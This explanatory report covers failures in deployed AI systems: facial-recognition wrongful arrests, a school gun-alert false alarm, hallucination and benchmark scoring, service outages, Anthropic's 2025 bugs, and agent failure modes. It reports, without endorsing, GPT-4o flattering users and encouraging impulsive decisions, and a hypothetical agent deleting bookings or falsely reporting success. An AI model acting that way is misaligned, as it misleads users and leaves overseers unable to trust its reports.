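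Next, the officer puts the look-alike into a photo line-up. In the United States this usually means six pictures, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. Police choose fillers who look like the suspect, so that the suspect doesn't stand out. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a Florida man named Robert Dillon, explains why the suspect is still likely to be the closest of the six to the face the witness remembers. The software picked the suspect for looking like the culprit, whereas the police picked the fillers for looking like the suspect. When the witness picks the suspect, the police seem to have two identifications, but the second depends on the first. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, called the result "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

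Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the line-up, and the witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If police found the suspect through a tip, an innocent suspect may look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who always picks somebody will then choose the innocent suspect one time in six, and being picked raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 83%. If the software found the suspect and witnesses pick an innocent look-alike 60% of the time, being picked raises the chance only to 57%.

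A federal court in Michigan accepted that witnesses are likely to select a false match from a set of photographs (quoted in ACLU, 2026). The case concerned Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The carjacking victim had picked her from a line-up. The judge found the arrest troubling but ruled for the officer in August 2025, saying Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest (Michigan Public, 2025).

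In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. Even if other courts adopt this principle, it won't help people like Woodruff as long as a line-up built around the match counts as corroboration.

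### Dillon, Williams and Choudhury

In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. According to Dillon's complaint, an officer photographed a computer screen showing the security video, and the lead investigator sent the pictures to nearby forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a face recognition program had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. When the investigator phoned him, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

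Another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who was "100%" sure that Dillon was the man, although she had been busy during the incident and had not seen everything. Nobody showed the pictures to the girl. The manager had also called the man a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lives 300 miles away. A search of licence plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county that day or on the days either side. Such cameras don't cover every road, so this proved little by itself, but it was another reason for doubt.

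According to the complaint, the warrant application left out the phone call, the plate search and the manager's remark about a regular customer. It included the 93% and presented the manager's choice as a second identification of the same man. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages suggesting he had spent an ordinary day at work, according to a local report cited in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

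These are one side's allegations, and the city says it doesn't comment on pending litigation. Kiowa County Press' *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* quotes an earlier remark by the Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search. He said that if an officer offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

Kimberlee Williams's case involved no line-up. After somebody impersonated customers at Maryland banks in 2019 and 2020, a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. A member ran it through face recognition and sent back the name of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. One detective in Montgomery County wrote that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone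 did one. A second detective compared the bank's pictures with old arrest photographs of Williams and said they showed the same woman. In his application for charges, he wrote only that the bank's investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect", so the court never learned about the use of face recognition.

Williams had been in Oklahoma with her family during the first thefts, and her social media posts recorded her location. She spent six months in jail in 2021, in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties, before prosecutors dropped the last charges. Montgomery County police declined to comment to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, citing an active investigation. Police in Anne Arundel County, which had also brought charges, said they corroborate outside tips before applying for charges.

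Police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, after the police database matched him with security camera footage. Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings on the day of the burglary, but police held him for almost ten hours. He told Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, that the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard. He said the officers who came to interview him knew he was the wrong man once they saw the footage and his picture.

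Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said it was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the match, and that racial profiling played no part. The same kind of check also failed in Williams's case. The force had also told Choudhury that bias in the software may have contributed. His picture was in the database from a 2021 arrest that led to no charge. Police have now added a second picture, which the software could also match to a stranger.

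### Why nobody knows how often this happens

In April 2024, Wessler counted at least seven such wrongful arrests in the United States. Two years later, Yu and Wessler published a list of 14 people with Williams's story. When Dillon sued in June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at "over a dozen". Biometric Update called Dillon the fifteenth, although he was already among the 14. News4JAX (2026) reported more than two dozen since 2019 and attributed the figure to Dillon's lawyers, but their amended complaint in July says 15. The person added to the 14 is apparently Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail after a search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

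Part of the disagreement comes from delay, as Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public. Compilers also seem to differ over which cases to include. The April list omits Osorio's 2024 arrest and Harvey Murphy's arrest, although Wessler had mentioned Murphy's lawsuit against Houston police in 2024.

None of these counts can be turned into an error rate. They leave out everyone whose case never became public, including people who never learned that police had used face recognition. There is also no national count of searches or of the arrests that follow them. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of the total if 1,000 arrests had followed a match, but 0.015% if there had been 100,000, and the real number of wrongful arrests could be far higher than 15. Most of the people on the list are Black, which fits the higher false match rates for Black people in some tests, but it also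 depends on whom the police search for. In Detroit, all nine searches in 2025 were for Black men.

### The alert that reviewers had already cancelled

In Baltimore County, a human check worked, but police still pointed guns at a schoolboy. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of Doritos after football practice. Omnilert, software that searches school camera footage for guns, raised an alert. The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

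| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Trained reviewers look at the picture and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | Police arrive, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the principal had opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture, The Banner reports. Zooming in on a phone can make a user overlook the message that cancels the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

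Fifteen people received the alert. The school system says it sends alerts to staff other than the reviewers "for awareness purposes", but a principal who believes a pupil has a gun will naturally act. The alert was weak evidence, since fewer than 1% of the thousands sent since 2023 had required a call to the police. WMAR, a local television station, reported that several officers at the scene thought the picture looked more like a bag than a weapon.

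The superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do. That may be true of the software and the reviewers, but the deployed system also includes the text messages and the principal. The school system has since retrained its administrators, and the inspector general recommended replacing the text messages with Omnilert's app and reviewing how many people receive alerts. The schools could also hold each alert until a reviewer confirms it, which would have prevented this incident but would delay the alert by a minute or two in a real shooting.

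### Judging faces after the machine has

Automation bias is relying too heavily on a machine's answer, and several experiments have tested for it with faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed volunteers pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. Accuracy fell when the label was wrong. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found a similar effect among 376 volunteers, whether they were told the label came from a computer or a person. People may therefore defer to any earlier verdict, and a colleague's "positive identification" could mislead an officer just as a computer's score does.

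*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) came closer to a police search. Its 149 volunteers compared a culprit's picture with three look-alikes, all presumably innocent. The researchers had randomly given the look-alikes scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, the volunteers rated the face with the top score as more similar to the culprit (4.2) than those with the middle (3.6) and bottom scores (3.2). But the scores had no effect on whom they accused, and they chose the face with each score about a third of the time. Perhaps even 84 seemed high, or perhaps the volunteers paid the scores little attention, since many failed a test of what they had read.

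More worryingly, 74% of the volunteers accused one of the three look-alikes, and only 25% said none of them was the culprit. In a second task, the researchers chose one candidate at random and described that person as having committed similar crimes, and volunteers accused that candidate most often. The detective in Williams's case had noted her earlier arrest for bad cheques.

These volunteers were not police officers, and professionals may do better. But Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which trained facial examiners made errors about 30% of the time, even though they had better pictures than police usually have.

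People also sometimes overrule correct machine advice. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers the answers of a system that was correct on every pair of faces. None of the volunteers matched its accuracy, even those who saw its answers. Volunteers who saw only "match" or "no match" were as accurate as those who saw a similarity score, but leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

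### What would make the checks work

The best remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's appearance, such as phone locations, payments or work records. Four of the 14 people on Yu and Wessler's list lived far from the crime, and police appear not to have checked whether they could have been there. In Dillon's case, the suspect had probably ordered by phone, so the restaurant's records might have given police his name.

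Many rules don't require independent evidence against the person the software found. Maryland's 2024 law bars a match from being the sole basis for probable cause, but doesn't specify what else the police must do. A detective could perhaps satisfy it by comparing two photographs. Indiana's law is better because it forbids a line-up unless there is other evidence against the person.

In a blind line-up, the officer who shows the photographs doesn't know which one is the suspect and so cannot give hints. This is worth doing, but an innocent look-alike would still resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the set. Choosing fillers who resemble the culprit's picture as closely as the suspect does should help more. The best way to display the faces is less clear. Dillon's lawyers object that the manager saw all six photographs together, which let her compare them. But Naser, Tessitore and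 colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, found that people searching a list of 50 candidates made fewer false identifications when they saw several faces at once than when they saw one at a time. That experiment imitated an Italian police search, so its result may not apply to line-ups of six.

Two findings weaken the case for hiding scores. Stewart and Kukucka found that scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not the final choices. Mueller and colleagues found that volunteers were more overconfident when they saw only a verdict than when they saw a score. Hiding a candidate's criminal record until the examiner has compared the faces has better support.

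A log of every search lets others check what happened. In Williams's case, nobody has established who ran the search, with which software or on which database. A log should include the picture, the full list of candidates, the later checks and the outcome. Police should also give this information to the judge who decides on a warrant. In Osorio's case, the judge saw "good reason" to think the detective would not have got the warrant with a full account.

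Detroit has gone further than most cities. In 2024 it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match and a line-up. The settlement bars police from arresting anyone on the basis of a match alone or a line-up held straight after one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024). Police also need independent evidence before holding the line-up. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists nine searches for 2025, one of which produced a lead, and no policy violations.

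Nine searches is 91% fewer than in 2023, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The new rules, which the department credits for the fall, can explain only part of it. The percentage implies about 100 searches in 2023, or eight a month. There were 28 in all of 2024, and the rules took effect that August. Even if all 28 took place before August, the rate had already halved to four a month, perhaps because of the lawsuits and the bad publicity.

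Detroit's police had only one lead in a year, so they had little opportunity to arrest the wrong person through their own searches. The fall doesn't show that the remaining matches are more accurate, that officers check them better, or how many crimes went unsolved. The department still considers the software useful, but it has no figures on how many arrests or convictions have followed from face recognition.

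The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Such an audit could give a much better estimate of the error rate than any list of known victims. The department told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

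## Why chatbots give false answers and AI services break

People usually ask a chatbot about a refund rule or a court case because they don't know the answer, so a false answer looks the same to them as a true one. An officer who doubts a face match, by contrast, can compare the two photographs. Some false answers come from the model, and others come from faults in the software and servers around it. Those faults can also take the whole service offline.

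### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

They trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to produce text like its training text. It can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can know only the ones it has read. To estimate how many it hasn't read, the researchers use a result from Alan Turing: the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of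 that person's birthday. Then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A model that imitates this text will supply dates for those people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

The paper's general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this method sorts a share *m* of the statements wrongly, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

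2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and false answers to a question. For birthdays *V*/*E* is below 1%, because there are 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a poor imitation of its training text.

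Chatbots can also miscount letters because they process text in tokens rather than individual letters. "DEEPSEEK", for example, may be split into D, EEP, SEE and K. When asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one. Models can also repeat false statements from their training text, which contains many.

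The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, has a more flexible scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

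The mathematics proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but not how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from those tests. Three of the four researchers also work at OpenAI, which decides what to reward in its own training. Still, a developer whose model says "I don't know" more often will rank lower on most leaderboards, and this probably has some effect.

### What a penalty for wrong answers changes

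Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.)

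Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. On 60 of them it has a 95% chance of being right, and on the other 40 it has a 30% chance. If it answers everything, it will average 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones. If it answers only the first 60, it will average 57 right and 3 wrong.

| | Answers all 100 | Answers 60, abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 69 | 57 |
| Wrong | 31 | 3 |
| Score with no penalty | 69 | 57 |
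| Score with a 3-point penalty | −24 | 48 |

Without the penalty, the model that guesses when unsure scores 12 points higher than the other model, despite making ten times as many errors. Adding the penalty puts it 72 points behind.

A model benefits from the rule only if it can sort the questions into the correct groups. If it assigned 80% confidence to guesses that had a 30% chance of being right, it would answer all 100 questions and score −24. Testers therefore measure calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. They group answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of answers in each group that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by the number of answers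 in each.

Post-training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but noticeably less so after training on rewards. Even a well-calibrated model can be unhelpful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet. So testers also measure how often a model abstains and how often it is right when it answers.

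### How current models score

The best-known test that penalises wrong answers comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original design, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore loses one point, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

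When the test appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 67.

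The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. The missing figures for the two Claude models in the table were calculated from their accuracy and net score, so they are approximate.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
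| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised questions | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Fable 5.2 makes half as many errors as its predecessor. This is apparently because it has learned more facts, since it leaves the same share of questions unanswered. When it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong answer more often than no answer.

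Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the current list. This rate can be misleading because a model that refuses to answer nearly every question will also have a low one. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude models hold the first three places, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score must be 64 or lower, which means it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

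Which of the two is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Suppose a cautious model gets 60% right and 1.6% wrong, also a hallucination rate of 4%. Its net score is 58, against 67 for Fable 5.2. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, as it would with a 90% confidence target, the cautious model would score about 46 and Fable 5.2 would score −29. Fable might well abstain more if the instructions included the larger penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to specify the target.

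There is little sign that developers have tuned their models to the published questions, though some may have done so in speech recognition. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found almost the same scores on its public and private questions.

The test measures recall of facts, which is only part of what people use chatbots for. OpenAI has also tested models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and used a second model with web access to look for factual errors. It reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one major error. The two shares can differ a lot. If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 20 independent claims, about a third of answers will contain an error.

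Companies' own figures can also change. In September 2026 the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave it a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Within about three hours the figures were 2% and 9.4%, according to Fortune (2026), which compared archived copies of the page. The change turned a threefold improvement into a nearly fivefold one. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users would get, which may be true, and it continued to revise the figure afterwards.

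### When the chatbot looks up the answer

Many chatbots search the web or a company's documents before they answer. The software finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. This helps with facts the model never learned, but it can fail at several steps. The search may return last year's price list, which nobody deleted. The software may cut off a passage just before a sentence that states an exception. The model may also misstate the right passage, or fill a gap with something it learned in training. In all of these cases, the answer can still link to a real page, and few users open the link.

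In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave an answer of this kind to Jake Moffatt, who had asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers just after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a page on the airline's website that said the reduction couldn't be claimed after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, so the cause of the error was never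 established.

Lawyers get less sympathy, because checking citations is part of their job. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports an October 2026 case in which a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the lawyer's invented citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case over those citations. A month later, a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but penalised only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

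An invented citation is one of the easier false answers to catch, because software can look up every case name in a legal database before a brief is filed. A real case that doesn't support the argument is much harder to detect. A company with a customer chatbot can keep one current version of each policy, have the chatbot quote the relevant sentence, and pass the question to a person when no passage answers it. Passing on the question is again a form of abstention, and it takes up some of the staff time that the chatbot was supposed to save.

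### How much downtime 99.9% allows

Availability is the share of time that a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% uptime can be down for about 8.8 of them. Most AI products depend on several services, however. A telephone assistant might need one to transcribe speech, another to run the language model and a third to look up the customer's account. If each has 99.9% uptime and they fail independently, all three work

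0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.7%

of the time, which leaves about 26 hours of downtime a year. Services that share a data centre tend to fail together, in which case the total is lower but a single fault can stop everything.

One of the longer ChatGPT outages of 2026 came on 25 November. *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026), a page from the outage tracker IsAIDownNow, shows errors for 4 hours and 24 minutes in ordinary conversations and in OpenAI's tools for coding and office work. OpenAI's status page moved the incident from "identified" to "monitoring" after an hour and a half, but service didn't return to normal for almost three more hours, according to the tracker. IsAIDownNow also logged 49 minutes of errors for paying users on 23 November, and further errors lasting 52 minutes on 30 November and 55 minutes on 1 December.

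Together these come to 7 hours in nine days, most of the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a year. But only some users had problems. If one request in ten failed during those hours, an engineer who counts failed requests would record the equivalent of a 42-minute total outage.

Trackers can disagree about how long an outage lasted. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026* (2026) reports a partial outage of 25 minutes, about half the other tracker's figure, but also lists the incident as ongoing because OpenAI hadn't marked it resolved. OpenAI warned that some voice conversations might not have been saved to users' chat histories, and uptime figures don't include such losses. A customer buying a service with "99.9% uptime" therefore has reason to ask what the seller counts as downtime.

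### Three bugs without an error message

A drop in answer quality can be harder to notice than an outage. In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers than usual for weeks while the service appeared to work normally. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what happened in unusual detail.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The first bug sends 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers |
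| 25–26 August | Two software changes introduce the other bugs |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads traffic makes the first bug much worse |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the change behind the second bug |
| 4 September | It fixes the first bug and begins to reverse the change behind the third |
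| 12 September | It reverses that change for another model, Opus 3 |

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs of up to a million tokens. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many more, because a user's follow-up messages tend to go to the server that handled the first. Two people with the same subscription could therefore have quite different experiences, so their complaints seemed to contradict each other.

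The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.

The third affected how the software chooses the next token. The software keeps the most probable candidates, until their probabilities add up to a limit such as 99%, and picks one of them at random. Claude runs on many chips at once, so the software has to compare probabilities across chips. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.4141 and 0.4146, for example, round to the same 16-bit number but remain different in 32 bits. Different parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token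 was dropped altogether.

Anthropic had noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and suspected it in two others. It then switched to the exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

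### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests on each change, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small group first. These checks missed the bugs. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of a task may not alter the final result that a benchmark checks. It also says the benchmarks were too noisy.

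Chance variation in test scores can hide a small bug. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model gets 80% right when it is working properly. Chance alone typically moves the score by nearly 2 percentage points. A bug that ruined 0.8% of answers would lower it by about 0.6 points, too little to stand out from chance variation. To detect that drop with reasonable confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 questions in each run. And a test that runs on separate servers can't detect a routing error on the public ones, however many questions it has.

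Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints began in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual complaints, and it didn't open an investigation until the end of the month. Its privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations, which protected users but made it harder to find examples. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different models and chips, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

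On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug began, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). It has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand, as many users suspect. The post-mortem gives no reason to doubt this, though customers cannot check it.

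### The update that flattered its users

A regression is a loss of quality caused by an update. One occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update had mostly passed OpenAI's tests, but the new version praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

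OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. In an A/B test, in which a small group gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

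The A/B test may have misled OpenAI. If people enjoy flattery, a test that counts thumbs-up ratings will record flattery as an improvement, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B test results are good, and will add tests for flattery.

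### What the standard safeguards miss

In a canary release, engineers give a new version to a small share of users first, so that any failure affects few people. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before opening it to all paying ChatGPT users. But a small release can miss rare faults. If a bug affects one request in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 requests has a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and somebody still has to recognise the result as a bug. The first users may also differ from later ones. Some faults depend on conditions that the trial doesn't include, as when Anthropic's routing error grew twentyfold after a separate change more than three weeks later.

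Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works well when engineers know which change caused the problem and can still run the old software. Anthropic first had to find out what to reverse because it had three overlapping bugs. Undoing the traffic change of 29 August would have removed most of the symptoms but left the original routing error in place. A rollback also doesn't undo what users have already done with bad answers, such as installing faulty code or acting on flattering advice.

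A fallback model takes over when the main one fails. If two services with 99.9% uptime failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 30 seconds a year. But they may share a cloud provider or a network, and the second may fail when it suddenly receives all of the first's traffic. The fallback may also be a weaker model, or respond differently to instructions the company wrote for the main one. The main limitation is that the software switches models only when it receives an error message or no reply. None of Anthropic's three bugs reliably produced either, so a customer with a working fallback would have kept using the degraded model.

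An error budget is the amount of failure a team will accept before it stops releasing new features and works on reliability. At 99.9% uptime, the budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes. The four ChatGPT incidents in November and December would have used nearly all of that if one request in ten had failed, and nearly ten times the budget if every request had. The budget gives engineers and managers an agreed rule for when to slow down, which they otherwise tend to argue about after each outage. But it covers only the failures the team counts, usually error messages and slow replies. The false answer about a bereavement fare would have been logged as a successful request. A company can set a second budget for wrong answers and, if its privacy rules allow, grade a sample of conversations against it, but the graders have to know the right answers.

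## How AI agents take wrong actions

An AI agent that gets a refund rule wrong can issue a refund itself through a payment system, so its mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it. A chatbot that makes the same mistake does no damage until a customer relies on its answer.

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI's definition emphasizes independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model's control over its own process and use of tools. Researchers may call a program an agent whether it makes one database query or works on a project all day, which makes failure rates hard to compare.

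### The loop and its weak points

An agent reads its task, makes a plan and calls a tool. To call a tool, the agent's model writes out the tool's name and settings, for example "refund, order 5512, $40". Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then takes another step or stops and reports to the user. It has no direct access to the database or the bank account and has only the tools' results to work from. On long tasks, the model's working text can grow longer than it can process, so the software keeps notes or summaries of the earlier steps.

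Every part of this loop can fail, even if no attacker has planted hidden instructions. The examples in the table are about an imaginary AI agent at an airline.

| Part of the loop | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the task | Misread instruction | Told to "clear" last year's bookings from a screen, the agent deletes them |
| Calling a tool | Wrong tool or setting | It cancels a ticket and buys a new one when a free change was available |
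| Reading the result | Misread error message | The payment system doesn't reply in time, so the agent charges the card again |
| Continuing | Stale notes | It offers a seat that was free an hour ago |
| Stopping | No stopping point | It keeps looking for a cheaper fare that doesn't exist |
| Reporting | False report of success | It tells the customer a confirmation is on its way, although the email tool returned an error |

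Charging a customer twice is an old problem in software. A bank may take the money but lose the connection before it replies, so a program that sends the request again can cause a second charge. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same one. This works equally well when an AI agent repeats the request, provided the software rather than the agent chooses the reference.

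Testers can score tool calls automatically if they know the right answer. In MultiCAT-Bench, one of the tests Lassiter and Bent describe, a response is correct if the model calls every required tool with the right settings, or calls none when none is needed. Another measure, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with ten opportunities that makes eight good choices, misuses one tool and overlooks one better tool scores 0.65. Neither score depends on the damage done, so reading the wrong file counts as much as deleting it.

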